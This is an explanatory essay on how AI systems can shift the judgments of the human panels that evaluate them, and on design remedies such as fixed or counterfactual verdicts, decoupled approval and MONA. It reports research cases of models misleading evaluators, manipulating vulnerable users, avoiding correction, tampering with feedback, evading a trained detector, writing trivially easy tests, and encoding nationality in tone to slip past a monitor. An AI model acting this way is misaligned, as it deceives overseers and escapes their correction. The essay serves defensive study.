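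Professionals may also fail to notice when something has influenced them. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers manipulated the listing prices of houses. These prices affected the valuations of estate agents with years of experience as much as those of undergraduates. The students admitted this, while the agents largely denied it. A city therefore shouldn't rely on asking judges whether the system has influenced them.

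Labelling the reports as AI-written probably won't help much either. Qazinform's *AI warning labels do not work* reports a study in which 1,601 Americans read AI-written policy arguments. Their support for the policies shifted by nearly 10 points, whether the label named an AI, a human expert or nobody.

None of these experiments tested a trained panel that deliberates, so their figures aren't estimates for one. Deliberation could help, because a member who has read the hospital's records can correct one who has read only the system's summary. It could also make things worse if judges repeat an AI's arguments without saying where they came from, as the analysts did, because their colleagues may take these arguments for independent opinions. The findings on lay opinion are a good reason to expect some influence on a panel and to measure it.

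### Systems trained on human approval

In most of the persuasion experiments, researchers told the AI to persuade people. A system can also learn to persuade because its training rewards approval.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) gave early evidence that AI systems can shift human judgment. Wen and colleagues used human feedback to train models to answer questions about long texts and to write programs, without asking them to mislead anyone. After the training, human evaluators who had only a few minutes per answer approved more of the models' work, although it was correct no more often. Their rate of accepting wrong answers rose by about 24 percentage points on the questions and 18 on the programs.

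In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams et al., 2024), models learned to single out the 2% of simulated users who rewarded harmful answers. The researchers tried adding safety training and using other models to filter out harmful answers. Both helped in some settings, but in others the manipulation only became subtler.

A similar problem has since reached the public. In 2025 OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that flattered users excessively. OpenAI said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. In Højmark and colleagues' 2026 tests, o3 became more responsive to its grader's supposed preferences as training went on, which suggests that the problem can arise with automated graders too.

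Hackenburg and colleagues' results help explain why approval is a poor training signal. Their participants felt they had learned as much from inaccurate claims as from accurate ones. A system rewarded for such ratings would lose little by getting facts wrong and could gain by adding more claims. The home-care city would create the same problem if it used its panel's verdicts to train the system that writes the reports.

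### How the measure changes the result

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) ran nine published automated tests of persuasiveness on the same fifteen models. In one test, the model plays a con artist who asks for donations. In others, it tries to get its partner to say a secret word, or rewrites a text to make it more convincing. The tests used other AI models or automatic scoring instead of a human audience.

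Seven models came first on at least one test. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two and last on another. The average correlation between rankings, excluding one unreliable test, was 0.25, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean no relation.

Some models refused certain tasks but not others, which made the agreement about a quarter lower than it would have been without refusals. The researchers scored each refusal as zero, so a model that could manipulate people but declined to would look unpersuasive. This is reasonable for measuring how the model currently behaves. But an auditor who wants to know what the system could do to a panel should score refusals separately, since further training or a differently worded task might remove them. The type of task also seemed to matter. Most tests of honest argument ranked the models roughly by general ability, while most tests of manipulation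 did not.

The results of experiments with people also depend on the measure. In the eight-week experiment, the open conversation had about 10 times the effect of the covert arguments in standard deviations, but 21 times the effect in percentage points on the yes-or-no question, partly because of rounding. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) measured both attitudes and behaviour and, as Hackenburg and colleagues note, showed that an AI's effects on the two can be uncorrelated. Plan B passes or fails on the panel's verdicts, so the city should measure changes in those verdicts and not only in the panel's stated opinion of the system.

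### Detecting drift in a panel

Judges change their minds for many reasons, and some of the variation is noise. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) had 63 researchers rate a set of research ideas twice. The experimenters included one human-written idea in both rounds without telling the researchers. The reliability of the ratings for its overall quality was about 0.59 to 0.74, where 1 would mean everyone gave the same rating both times. A city that only compared its panel's verdicts in January and December could mistake such variation for the system's influence, or dismiss real influence as noise.

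To separate the system's effect from other causes, the city can randomly assign judges to two panels, one that deals with the system and a control group that never does. It can then compare how much each group's judgments change. If both groups become more lenient by 4 points, the cause is probably something other than the system, such as the local news. If the panel that deals with the system becomes more lenient by 12 points and the control group by 4, the best estimate of the system's effect is 8 points.

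Both groups should judge the same anchor cases, which are written descriptions of outcomes that stay the same all year. The city should mix these with new cases, so that judges are less likely to recognise them, and keep them away from the system. Two kinds of anchor case would be useful:

- Some should state every relevant fact, for example that six clients in a hundred fell and waited more than two hours for help. If verdicts on these change, the judges' standards or their attention have probably changed.
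- Others should describe only the policy, such as replacing visits with phone calls, and leave the judges to infer its effects. If only these verdicts change, the panel's beliefs about the facts have probably changed, and the city can check those beliefs against hospital records.

Anchor cases don't show whether the panel treats real outcomes differently. To find out, the city can ask outsiders to judge a mix of real cases from January and December without telling them the dates or the panel's verdicts. The outsiders should work from independent records instead of the system's reports. Suppose the panel called 40% of cases harmful in January and 25% in December. If the outsiders find the same rates, care has probably improved. If they find harm in 40% of the cases from both months, the panel has probably become more lenient.

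### How many judges and cases

The usual convention is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and ask for an 80% chance of detecting a real shift. If each judge gives one yes-or-no verdict, the number of judges needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the proportions of "harmful" verdicts in the two groups. The 1.96 comes from the 5% limit and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. To detect a fall from 60% to 50%, the city would need

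$$n = \frac{7.84 \times (0.24+0.25)}{0.01} \approx 385$$

judges in each group. Halving the shift to 5 points would raise the number to about 1,530.

Few cities could recruit so many. They can do better by having each judge score several anchor cases from 0 to 100, before and after. Suppose the scores have a standard deviation of 24 and a reliability of 0.65, roughly the middle of the range in the study of researchers. When a judge scores one case again, the change then has a standard deviation of about

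$$24 \times \sqrt{2(1-0.65)} \approx 20$$

Some of this change affects all of a judge's scores, because some people become stricter or more lenient in general. Suppose that part has a standard deviation of 8, and the remaining case-by-case noise one of about 18.3. With *n* judges in each group and *k* cases per judge, the smallest shift the city could expect to detect is

$$2.80 \times \sqrt{2\left(\frac{8^2}{n}+\frac{18.3^2}{nk}\right)}$$

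| Judges in each group | 5 anchor cases | 20 anchor cases | 100 anchor cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 15.1 points | 11.9 points | 10.8 points |
| 30 | 8.3 points | 6.5 points | 5.9 points |
| 100 | 4.5 points | 3.6 points | 3.3 points |

Adding cases reduces the noise within each judge's scores but not the differences between judges, so beyond about 20 cases, adding judges helps more. With 20 cases, the city would need 51 judges in each group to detect a shift of 5 points. With nine judges, it could just about detect an effect as large as one conversation produced in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, but it would almost certainly miss the 1.9 points that remained months later. The formula also slightly underestimates how many judges are needed when groups are this small.

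A panel of nine can learn more if it asks only whether its own members' judgments have changed. General differences between judges then no longer count as noise, because the city is interested only in these nine people. With 20 cases per member, the city could detect a shift of about 4 points, but it would still need a control group to tell whether the AI system caused the shift.

All these calculations assume that judges score cases independently. If nine judges discuss a case and agree on one score, their scores count as closer to one observation than nine, so judges should score the anchor cases privately before any discussion.

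The city should also decide in advance how large a shift is too large and what it will do if the panel's shift exceeds that limit, such as having outsiders judge every disputed plan again. Otherwise, whoever benefits from the system can look at the results and then argue that the shift is acceptable. Frequent checks need a stricter standard of evidence. If each check has a 5% risk of a false alarm, four independent checks a year have a 19% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

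A panel may have drifted even if a test finds no significant shift. Suppose the limit is 5 points towards leniency, and nine judges with 20 cases each appear to have become 2 points more lenient than their control group. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points stricter to 10 points more lenient, so the true shift could be twice the limit. A safer rule would trust the panel only if the whole interval lies below the limit. A panel of nine judges who had not drifted would pass that test about 22% of the time, while a panel of 51 would pass it about 80% of the time.

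## Fixing the judgments in advance

Measuring drift in a panel takes more judges than most cities could recruit, and the system may have acted on altered verdicts for a year before anyone detects the drift. A designer can instead define harm by judgments that the system cannot change. These can be judgments that the judges made before the system started, or those they would have made if the system had never acted.

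Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, explain the idea with an envelope. Suppose we tell a new AI system to maximise the reward function that somebody wrote down and put in an envelope an hour ago. If the system follows this instruction, it gains nothing by tampering with the envelope, because it can't change what the person wrote. If we tell it to maximise whatever the envelope will contain in an hour, it can write its own reward function and put it inside. We could also tell it to maximise what the envelope would have contained in an hour if we had never switched the system on. It could still slip in a note of its own, but the note wouldn't be evidence of what the envelope would otherwise have contained.

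### Records, frozen models and counterfactual verdicts

A fixed verdict is a verdict, or a rule for giving verdicts, that people settle before the system acts. The simplest kind is a record. Judges read descriptions of possible outcomes and rule on each one, and the harm predicate later looks up their rulings. Most real outcomes won't be on the list, so the designer also needs a rule for the rest. Counting unlisted outcomes as harmful prevents the system from doing anything new, while counting them as harmless means it can gain by finding something terrible that nobody thought to list.

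A frozen model covers more cases. The designer trains a model to predict the judges' verdicts and then stops training it, so that later changes in the judges don't affect it. The model can classify outcomes that no judge has considered, but it will get some wrong, and a system that searches through many plans will tend to find those mistakes. Suppose the model wrongly passes one in a hundred of the plans that the panel would call harmful. If the home-care software generates 5,000 plans and the panel would object to 4,000 of them, about 40 harmful plans get through. If cutting care saves more money than anything else, one of those 40 will probably rank first. The model would be very accurate in a test on randomly chosen plans, but the plan that the city carries out would probably be one of its errors.

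A counterfactual verdict is the verdict the judges would have given if the system had not acted, or had followed a harmless default policy. It can reflect changes in the judges that the system didn't cause. For example, if the judges would have read a new medical study anyway, the study's influence on them is included. But nobody observes a counterfactual verdict, so the system has to estimate it.

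### When asking a question chooses the answer

Armstrong and colleagues study systems that learn what they should maximise while they are already acting. In one example, a child will become a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever goal a parent recommends, but can ask only one parent. Banking is the easier goal, so a child who adopts it scores 10, while one who adopts medicine scores 1. Whether the child is really learning depends on what the parents would say.

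- If the parents are certain to agree, but the child doesn't know on which career, asking either of them reveals a fact that the child can't change. This learning process is uninfluenceable.
- If the mother is certain to say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the child knows this, the child chooses the career by choosing whom to ask. This process is riggable.
- If each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other, the chance of "banker" is 50% whichever parent the child asks. The process is unriggable, because the child can't push the expected answer in either direction. It is still influenceable, because when the parents disagree, the answer depends on whom the child asks.

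To state this generally, let *h* be a complete history, meaning everything the system did and observed. A learning process assigns each reward function *R* a probability, given *h*. The process is uninfluenceable if we can write that probability as

$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_{\mu} P(R \mid \mu)\; P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here μ is a possible environment, which includes facts such as what each parent would say. P(*R* | μ) is the probability that *R* is the right reward function in that environment, whatever the system does there. The history matters only as evidence about which environment the system is in.

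For the weaker property, let *e*(*h*) be the average of the reward functions after history *h*, weighted by their probabilities. The process is unriggable if, from any point *h_m* in the history,

$$\sum_{h} P(h \mid h_m, \pi)\; e(h)$$

is the same for every policy π. Every uninfluenceable process is also unriggable.

A system with a riggable process may give up points to get the answer it prefers. Suppose the mother will say "banker", the father will say "doctor", and the system loses one point if it asks the mother.

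| | Score if banking is the goal | Score if medicine is the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 |

Asking the father is better under either goal. But the child compares the 9 from asking the mother with the 1 from asking the father, and asks the mother. The child accepts a sure loss to end up with the easier goal. Armstrong and colleagues prove that a system with an unriggable process never does this when it follows its best policy. For any riggable process, some reassignment of the reward functions would lead the system to accept such a loss. A home-care system that could choose between two panels, one known to tolerate phone calls, might likewise spend public money to have the tolerant panel hear its case.

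An unriggable process can still go badly wrong. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent normally earns a point if its own side wins. Before the flip, it can swap the rewards so that it earns the point if its side loses. Either way, it has a 50% chance of ending up with a reward for a white win, so the process is unriggable. The agent makes the swap, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. An auditor who checked only how often each reward function came up would find nothing wrong.

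A theorem shows that, if we allow enough possible environments, every unriggable process has the same expected results as some uninfluenceable one. This seems to make the gap between the two properties less important, but the matching reward functions can be strange. For the child whose parents answer independently, one such match uses one and a half times the banking reward minus half the medicine reward whenever both parents would say "banker". A designer who wants protection from manipulation should therefore ask for an uninfluenceable process whose reward functions make sense.

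### Building a counterfactual verdict

Armstrong and colleagues give a method for making any learning process uninfluenceable. The designer picks a default policy π₀. For each possible environment, we then work out what the original process would have concluded if the system had followed the default:

$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_{h} P(h \mid \pi_0, \mu)\; P(R \mid h)$$

This formula doesn't include the policy the system actually follows. If the default is to ask the mother, the right career is whatever she would say, and the child gains nothing by asking somebody else.

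They tested the method in a small grid world. The agent starts with money one square to the north and a stethoscope one square to the south. The father stands one square to the west and the mother two squares to the east. The agent earns 10 points for reaching the money if the goal is banking, or 1 point for reaching the stethoscope if the goal is medicine. It loses 0.1 points with every step. The standard agent adopts the goal named by the first parent it visits, and until then it gives each goal half weight. The counterfactual agent uses the goal that the mother would name. The scores in the table are based on the mother's answer for both agents.

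| What the agent knows about the parents | Standard agent | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|
| The mother will say "banker", the father "doctor" | 9.5: visits the mother, then goes back for the money | 9.9: goes straight to the money |
| Both will say "doctor" | −0.1: visits nobody and takes the money | 0.9: takes the stethoscope |
| All four combinations are equally likely | 2.45: visits the father, who is nearer | 5.0: visits the mother |
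| They agree, but it doesn't know on what | 5.2: visits the father | 5.2: visits the father |

The 9.5 is another sure loss. The standard agent knows what the mother will say, but her answer doesn't count until the agent walks over and hears it.

The −0.1 is more worrying for a harm panel. The standard agent knows that both parents would say "doctor", but banking keeps half its weight as long as the agent asks neither. It then values taking the money at 4.9, while asking would leave it with a goal worth less than 1. A home-care system built this way could avoid showing plan B to a panel it expects to object.

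The experiment scores both agents by the counterfactual agent's own standard, so the standard agent could at best tie. It shows what a riggable agent does wrong, but not whether the mother gives good advice. Someone has to choose the default policy and justify that choice.

The system also has to estimate what would have happened under that default. Everitt and colleagues see an advantage here over treating verdicts as evidence, which requires the designer to specify how often misled judges go wrong. A counterfactual system can learn from experience how judges respond, then predict how they would have responded under the default. This requires their responses to follow stable patterns that are the same under the default as in what actually happens. Under assumptions like those for direct learning, the system's only reason to influence feedback is then to make it more informative about the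 counterfactual verdict. But the calculation can take a lot of computation, and it gets harder with time. Predicting what the home-care panel would have thought after five years without the system requires guessing at five years of news, elections and illnesses in the members' families.

A counterfactual system may also ignore real corrections. Suppose the bedroom sensors in plan C frighten clients with dementia, and the panel responds with a new rule against installing such devices without a relative's consent. A panel in a city without sensors would never have considered the question. The counterfactual verdict therefore excludes the new rule, even though the panel adopted it for a good reason and the system manipulated no one.

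### Plans B and C under a fixed verdict

In the home-care example, all of these methods rule out plan B, because the panel whose judgment counts hasn't read a year of the system's reports. Their results differ for plan C, which the panel accepts only after the hospital has tested the sensors.

| Standard | Plan B | Plan C | The system picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict recorded today | 60% | 30% | A |
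| Counterfactual verdict, if nobody had switched the system on | about 60% | about 30% | A |
| Counterfactual verdict, if the hospital had run its own small trial of sensors | about 60% | about 4% | C |
| Rule recorded today that depends on the hospital's test | about 60% | about 4% | C |

Without the system, the hospital has no sensors to test, so the panel never changes its mind. A counterfactual verdict can therefore leave out new evidence just as an old record does. It allows plan C only if the designer chooses a default in which somebody gathers the evidence.

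The rule in the last row is often the easier solution. Today's panel might agree to count sensors as harmless if an independent test finds that nurses reach clients at least as quickly as before. The result depends on how well the sensors work, and the system can't change that by persuading the panel. The city would still have to keep the system away from the test, since it might otherwise choose which homes take part. Conditional rules like this work for doubts that the panel can name in advance, but nobody on today's panel would have thought to write one about frightened clients with dementia.

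### Scoring the future by today's standard

A record offers no protection if the system can replace the file that contains it. Everitt and colleagues describe a design, current-reward optimisation, under which the system gains nothing by replacing the file. They trace the design to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing programs that could rewrite any part of their own code, including the part that scored them.

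An ordinary agent maximises the sum of the scores it will receive, and each score comes from whatever reward function is in force at the time:

$$\sum_{t} R(S_t; \Theta_t)$$

*S_t* is the state of the world at step *t*, and Θ_t is the reward function in force then. Such an agent can gain by changing Θ_t. A current-reward agent choosing an action at step *k* instead scores the whole imagined future by the reward function it has now:

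$$\sum_{t>k} R(S_t; \Theta_k)$$

An AI system that judges plans by its current reward function gains nothing by editing that function to score everything highly, because it scores the result by the unedited version.

But the reward function may still change, for example because the city corrects a mistake. The agent will then choose its actions using the new version. How it treats a correction depends on whether it accounts for this switch when it plans.

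An agent that plans for future changes can foresee that a correction would make it stop pursuing its current goal, so it has a reason to prevent the correction. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid world, where the starting reward function wrongly favours rocks, this agent avoids the user who would correct it and keeps collecting rocks.

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function plans as if it would always use the present one. It has no reason to prevent a correction or to cause one. In the same grid world, it doesn't avoid the user, so it gets corrected and ends up collecting diamonds.

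The proofs rest on assumptions about the reward function:

- **Private:** it affects the world only through what the agent does.
- **State-based:** the score at each step depends on the state of the world, and not on which reward function is in force at that step.
- **Uninformative:** it reveals nothing about how the world will develop.

If all three assumptions hold, an agent that plans for changes to its reward function can have only one reason to influence the function, which is to preserve it. An agent that ignores such changes has no reason to influence the function as long as the first two assumptions hold.

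A city's definition of harm could easily break these assumptions. If the city publishes the definition, care companies will react to it, so it isn't private. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent might then change its reward function to convince others that it will cooperate. As a precaution, the designer might also add a clause that counts any change to the definition as harmful. The definition would then no longer be state-based, and even an agent that ignores future changes could have a reason to resist a correction.

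Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two agents depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let people change it. When nobody is sure how to define harm, letting people change the reward function usually matters more. But the agent that allows this ignores future changes, so it doesn't prepare for them. The home-care system might sign a ten-year contract for sensors a week before the panel reconsiders whether to allow the sensors.

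### People who change under a fixed standard

Fixing the standard stops the system from gaining by changing it, but the system may still change people to do well by that standard. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man called Derek has one great ambition, to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but once he lived as a poet, he would hate it.

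If the assistant uses Derek's starting preferences, it pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he would score every step at −10. A counterfactual standard doesn't help him, because without the assistant he would never have become a poet and learned that he hates it, so he would still have the ambition. An assistant that followed his opinion at each step would have left him alone, but the same rule lets a system turn Bob into a conspiracy theorist.

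One could reply that Derek knew poetry might make him unhappy and wanted it anyway. That is a fair defence of the assistant's first push, but a much weaker one of the hundredth, when Derek has tried the life, no longer wants it, and can't get the assistant to take notice.

A system can also try to stop people's preferences from changing. The same paper describes a cooking game in which a robot helps a human player who starts out caring about delivering soups, but comes to enjoy whatever task they do. If the player puts an onion in a pot, they will start to like working with onions. A robot that maximises the player's starting preferences would block their way to the pot, even when adding the onion would raise the team's score. Similarly, a care system that had recorded its clients' preference for staying at home might keep them away from a day centre because they would come to enjoy it.

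The starting judgments may also have been bad. If Bob already believes in conspiracy theories when he first uses the system, it will keep showing them to him, and if he stops believing them, it will convert him again. The paper calls this reward lock-in and warns that periodically retraining the system on Bob's preferences might not end it, because a converted Bob would ask for more conspiracy theories.

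### Tying "harmful" to the judges we actually have

Philosophers had a version of this idea long before anyone built it into software. *Dispositional Theories of Value* (Smith, Lewis and Johnston, 1989) discusses response-dependent theories, which tie value to what people would favour under suitable conditions. David Lewis defended one such theory, and *What Would Lewis Do?* (Nolan, 2021) reports that he called his position "subjectivism with bells and whistles".

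These theories seem to imply that cruelty would become good if we all became disposed to favour it, which is the worry behind Blackburn's example of maltreated animals. The standard repair is rigidification, which ties the concept to the dispositions we actually have now. The phrase "the mayor" may refer to someone else after the next election, but "the person who is mayor today" will still refer to the same person. In the same way, a rigidified definition counts cruelty as bad even in an imagined world where everybody favours it, because we judge that world by our own dispositions, not theirs.

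Lewis doubted that this removes the worry. The people in the imagined world could define "good" in the same way. Their phrase "the dispositions we actually have" would refer to their own dispositions, and they would have as much right to call cruelty good as we have to call it bad. Rigidification makes the worry harder to state in our language, but our standards still depend on the dispositions we happen to have.

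The home-care city wants to stop a system from changing what counts as harm. Tying the definition to the panel as it was on the first of March does that, because no later report can alter what the panel thought on that day. In that respect, Lewis's doubt matters less for the city. But it matters more in another way, because the date gives the panel's opinions no extra authority. If the city had recorded the verdicts a year later, after the panel had read the system's reports, it would have fixed the definition just as firmly to a panel that didn't mind the falls.

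### Is a frozen definition lock-in?

Critics of freezing judgments can point to past mistakes. A panel that recorded its verdicts in 1950 would probably have seen nothing harmful in a teacher caning a pupil. Checking the facts would not have corrected this, because the panel knew what caning was. Its standards had to change, and a system that used its verdicts today would still permit caning. The mistakes in today's standards are presumably just as hard for us to see.

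A defender of freezing can reply that every alternative also entrenches something. If the city uses the later verdict instead, it may entrench whatever standards suit the system, and those have even less claim to respect than the standards of 1950. A harm predicate also limits only what one system may do, so the residents can still argue, vote, pass laws and change their minds. If they come to dislike the definition, they can switch the system off. Most people accept similar limits from a constitution, provided they can amend it.

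The strength of this reply depends partly on how widely the system is used. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* defines reward lock-in as a system unnaturally keeping one person at one set of preferences while they interact. The paper contrasts this with value lock-in, which advanced AI might cause across a whole society, and adds that the two might overlap if a system is widespread and people interact with it for long enough. A frozen definition in one city's scheduling software falls far short of that. If every care system in a country copied the same frozen model, people would grow old under its definition of acceptable care and might stop imagining any other. They could still change the definition, but they would have less and less reason to do so.

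Both sides could accept a definition that people can replace, as long as their judgment is still their own when they replace it. They disagree about how likely this is. Someone who thinks institutions rarely revisit a standard that seems to work will regard almost any freeze as the start of lock-in. Revision will seem the greater danger to those who expect a capable system to corrupt any process it can reach.

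Counterfactual verdicts are a compromise, but they leave out any moral progress that depends on the system. In 1950, a system might have changed the panel's mind about caning decades early by showing it honest evidence of what caning did to children, and the counterfactual verdict would have ignored that change.

### Revising the definition without the system's hand in it

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process will almost certainly be riggable if people can modify it while the system is running. To make the process uninfluenceable, people therefore have to settle a great deal rigorously in advance. A city that wants to revise its definition of harm has to accept some risk of rigging and try to limit it.

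One way to begin is to remove the system's reason to interfere. Suppose plan A saves 10 a year and plan B saves 25, but a plan scores nothing if it fails the 5% test. The city will revise its definition after one year. The system runs plan A in the first year, and if its reports make the panel more lenient, the revised definition will allow plan B in the second. A system that counts each year's savings under the definition then in force expects 10 + 25 = 35 if it influences the panel and 10 + 10 = 20 if the definition stays the same, so it gains 15 by influencing the panel.

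If the system scores both years by today's definition and ignores the coming revision, it gains nothing from a lenient panel, because plan B fails that definition in both years. If it planned for the revision while still scoring by today's definition, it could foresee that next year it might switch to plan C, which also fails today's definition and so scores 0. It would then gain 10 by preventing the panel from seeing the hospital's test.

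Everitt and colleagues suggest a design that combines this with uninfluenceable learning. The system learns from judgments it can't influence and plans for what it might learn. But it ignores the possibility that people will change the learning process itself, so it has no reason to stop them. If the learning causes trouble, for example because the system dismisses a real correction as something the counterfactual panel would never have said, people can replace the process with one that simply uses the reward function they supply.

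None of this prevents accidental influence, and a panel that has become lenient by accident will carry that leniency into the revision. So the city also needs rules for the revision itself:

- It should set the dates in advance. If the system can ask for a review, a review may come just after a run of good news.
- The panel should work from evidence that the system neither wrote nor selected, such as the hospital's own records of falls.
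- The panel should record whether it is changing the definition because of new facts or because of new standards. An auditor can check the facts.
- The old definition should stay in force until the new one is complete, so that there is never a period in which nothing counts as harmful.

New standards are harder to check. The city could require two panels, chosen a year apart, to agree before it relaxes a standard, while letting a single panel tighten one. This makes sense if the system's influence mostly pushes towards leniency, but standards that are mistakenly strict would last longer. If today's panel rejected sensors because it thought machines have no place in a bedroom, and later panels disagreed, clients would wait at least another year for sensors that help nurses reach them sooner.

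## Isolating the judges from the system they judge

People who revise a definition of harm need judges the system hasn't influenced. One way to get them is decoupling, which means evaluating an action using people or feedback that the action could not have affected. Exam boards do this when they send papers to markers who have never met the pupils, so charming a teacher won't raise a pupil's mark. A designer can decouple the ratings that train a system, pick evaluators it can't reach, or arrange a panel's working conditions so that the system can't influence its members.

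### Rating an action that the system did not take

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) describes an automated assistant that regularly asks its user how satisfied they are and learns to get more favorable answers. The assistant may become more useful, or it may gradually turn the user into someone who gives high ratings. In ordinary training, the user rates an action after the system takes it, so an action that sways the user can raise its own rating.

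Under decoupled approval, the system draws two actions independently from the same policy. It carries out one of them and asks a supervisor about the other, which is the query. Training uses only the answer to the query:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \alpha\,\tilde d\;\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)$$

Here *w* is the set of adjustable numbers that determine the policy π, *s* is the current situation, *k* is the query (the action the system asks about), and *d̃* is the rating that reaches the system, which may be corrupted. The term after *d̃* is the direction in which to adjust *w* to make *k* more likely, and α sets the size of the adjustment. A high rating therefore makes the system more likely to choose the action it asked about, regardless of which action it took. The supervisor has to account for long-term consequences in each rating, because the system counts only the current rating.

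Suppose the home-care system chooses each month between a frank report and a flattering one. An uninfluenced panel would give the frank report 7 points and the flattering one 4. But publishing the flattering report puts the panel in a good mood, which adds 5 points to every rating it gives that month. In ordinary training, the flattering report scores 9 and the frank one 7, so the system learns to flatter. Now suppose the system publishes each kind half the time and separately picks at random which kind to ask the panel to rate.

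| Report the panel rates | Rating if the frank report was published | Rating if the flattering report was published | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frank | 7 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Flattering | 4 | 9 | 6.5 |

The good mood raises both averages by 2.5 points. The frank report stays 3 points ahead, and the system learns to be frank.

The general proof is short. Let *c* be the amount that the system's action adds to every rating. It depends on the action, but the query is independent of the action, so we can separate the two expectations:

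$$\mathbb{E}\left[c\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\right] = \mathbb{E}[c]\;\mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s)\right]$$

The last factor is zero, because the probabilities of all possible queries always add up to 1:

$$\sum_k \pi_w(k \mid s)\,\nabla_w \log \pi_w(k \mid s) = \nabla_w \sum_k \pi_w(k \mid s) = \nabla_w 1 = 0$$

No adjustment can make every action more likely at once, so a bonus that all queries share has no effect on average. This works even if the supervisor doesn't notice the tampering.

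The proof requires the influence to change all ratings in a situation by the same amount. Uesato and colleagues think this requirement is too strong for many real settings. It isn't met by what they call self-aggrandizing actions, which raise the ratings of queries about themselves. Plan B's reports are probably self-aggrandizing, because they make the panel more lenient about phone calls but not about everything else.

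Suppose instead that publishing a flattering report adds 8 points to the panel's ratings of flattering reports and nothing to those of frank ones. If the system publishes flattering reports with probability *p*, their average rating is 4 + 8*p*, which exceeds the frank reports' 7 once *p* is above 3/8. A system that rarely flatters at the start will learn to stop, while one that flatters half the time will learn to do it always. Uesato and colleagues suspect that decoupling can still prevent tampering when self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough, but they left a rigorous treatment to later work. A city could rely on this only if it had reason to believe that its system was mostly frank before training began.

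The city could also have the panel rate each action before the system carries it out. An action can't corrupt a rating the panel has already given. But the system would have to wait for the panel before every action, and a report from last month could still affect this month's ratings.

### Apples and movable blocks

Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in a simulated 3D world where an avatar collects apples. Small apples are worth 1 point. A large one behind a locked door is worth 10, and taking it ends the episode. The world stores the avatar's feedback as the distance between two blocks, so the avatar can change its feedback by pushing or throwing them. An episode counted as tampering if the feedback the avatar received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

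| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average score from apples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard training with a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval without decoupling | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Feedback sent directly, so that moving the blocks gains nothing | 6% | 14.8 |

The decoupled avatar disturbed the blocks no more often than an avatar with nothing to gain from doing so. With a different learning algorithm, decoupling helped less, reducing tampering from 26% of episodes to 12%.

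Training a system against a test for manipulation can teach it to evade the test. The detector, a neural network trained on labelled examples, caught every episode of tampering by a standard avatar that was not in its training data. But a new avatar trained against the detector learned to spin between the two blocks, moving each one a little at a time, and it tampered undetected in 46% of episodes.

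These results are old, and a city can't use the percentages to estimate how often a current language model would try to influence its panel. The avatars learned simple games from scratch, and each figure averages two training runs. No human judges took part, because the approval came from another neural network that had already learned the game.

### Approval one step at a time

Most of the improvement in the apple game came before decoupling was added. Approval alone cut tampering from 78% to 18%, because the avatar counted only its current rating. It threw blocks that lay on its way to the apples, but it had no reason to go looking for other blocks.

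Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, apply the same idea to language models. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an early action can earn credit for whatever it makes possible later. MONA counts only the current step and gets the foresight from an overseer instead. At step *i*, the system picks the action that maximises

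$$r^I(s_i, a_i) + r^A(s_i, a_i)$$

where *r^I* is the immediate reward and *r^A* is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. A plan that works for reasons the overseer can't follow earns nothing extra.

In one test, a language model turned a programming task into a set of test cases and then wrote code to pass them. It earned points both for writing correct test cases and for passing them, so it produced part of the evidence used to evaluate it. With ordinary training, it learned to write test cases that were correct but so simple that poor code passed. MONA used the same ratings, but writing the test cases earned no credit for the code that later passed them. The resulting model scored lower on its own test cases but higher on a separate, more thorough set.

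Another test comes closer to selective framing. A model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after reading only the summary. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct answer, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The model with ordinary training avoided the penalty and still scored higher than it could have without using nationality, because it had learned, without being told to, to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For example, it wrote a favourable summary for a Welsh teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113, but warned that the margin was extremely low for an English teacher with identical finances. When the model was trained with MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to its decisions.

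The second step of the loan test plays the role of a home-care panel that sees only the output of an earlier step. Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA removes the incentive to control later states and later rewards. A January report therefore earns no reward for making the panel more lenient in June. But the system can still gain by misleading the overseer about the action under review, and they state that MONA can't fix flattery that is rewarded within a single step.

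The length of a step therefore matters. If the city treats plan B and its twelve reports as one action, a year of softening can fit inside one step. If it rates each report separately, no report can be credited for how the panel receives the next one. Shorter steps are also easier to evaluate, and Farquhar and colleagues advise designers to make each step no larger than they can evaluate accurately.

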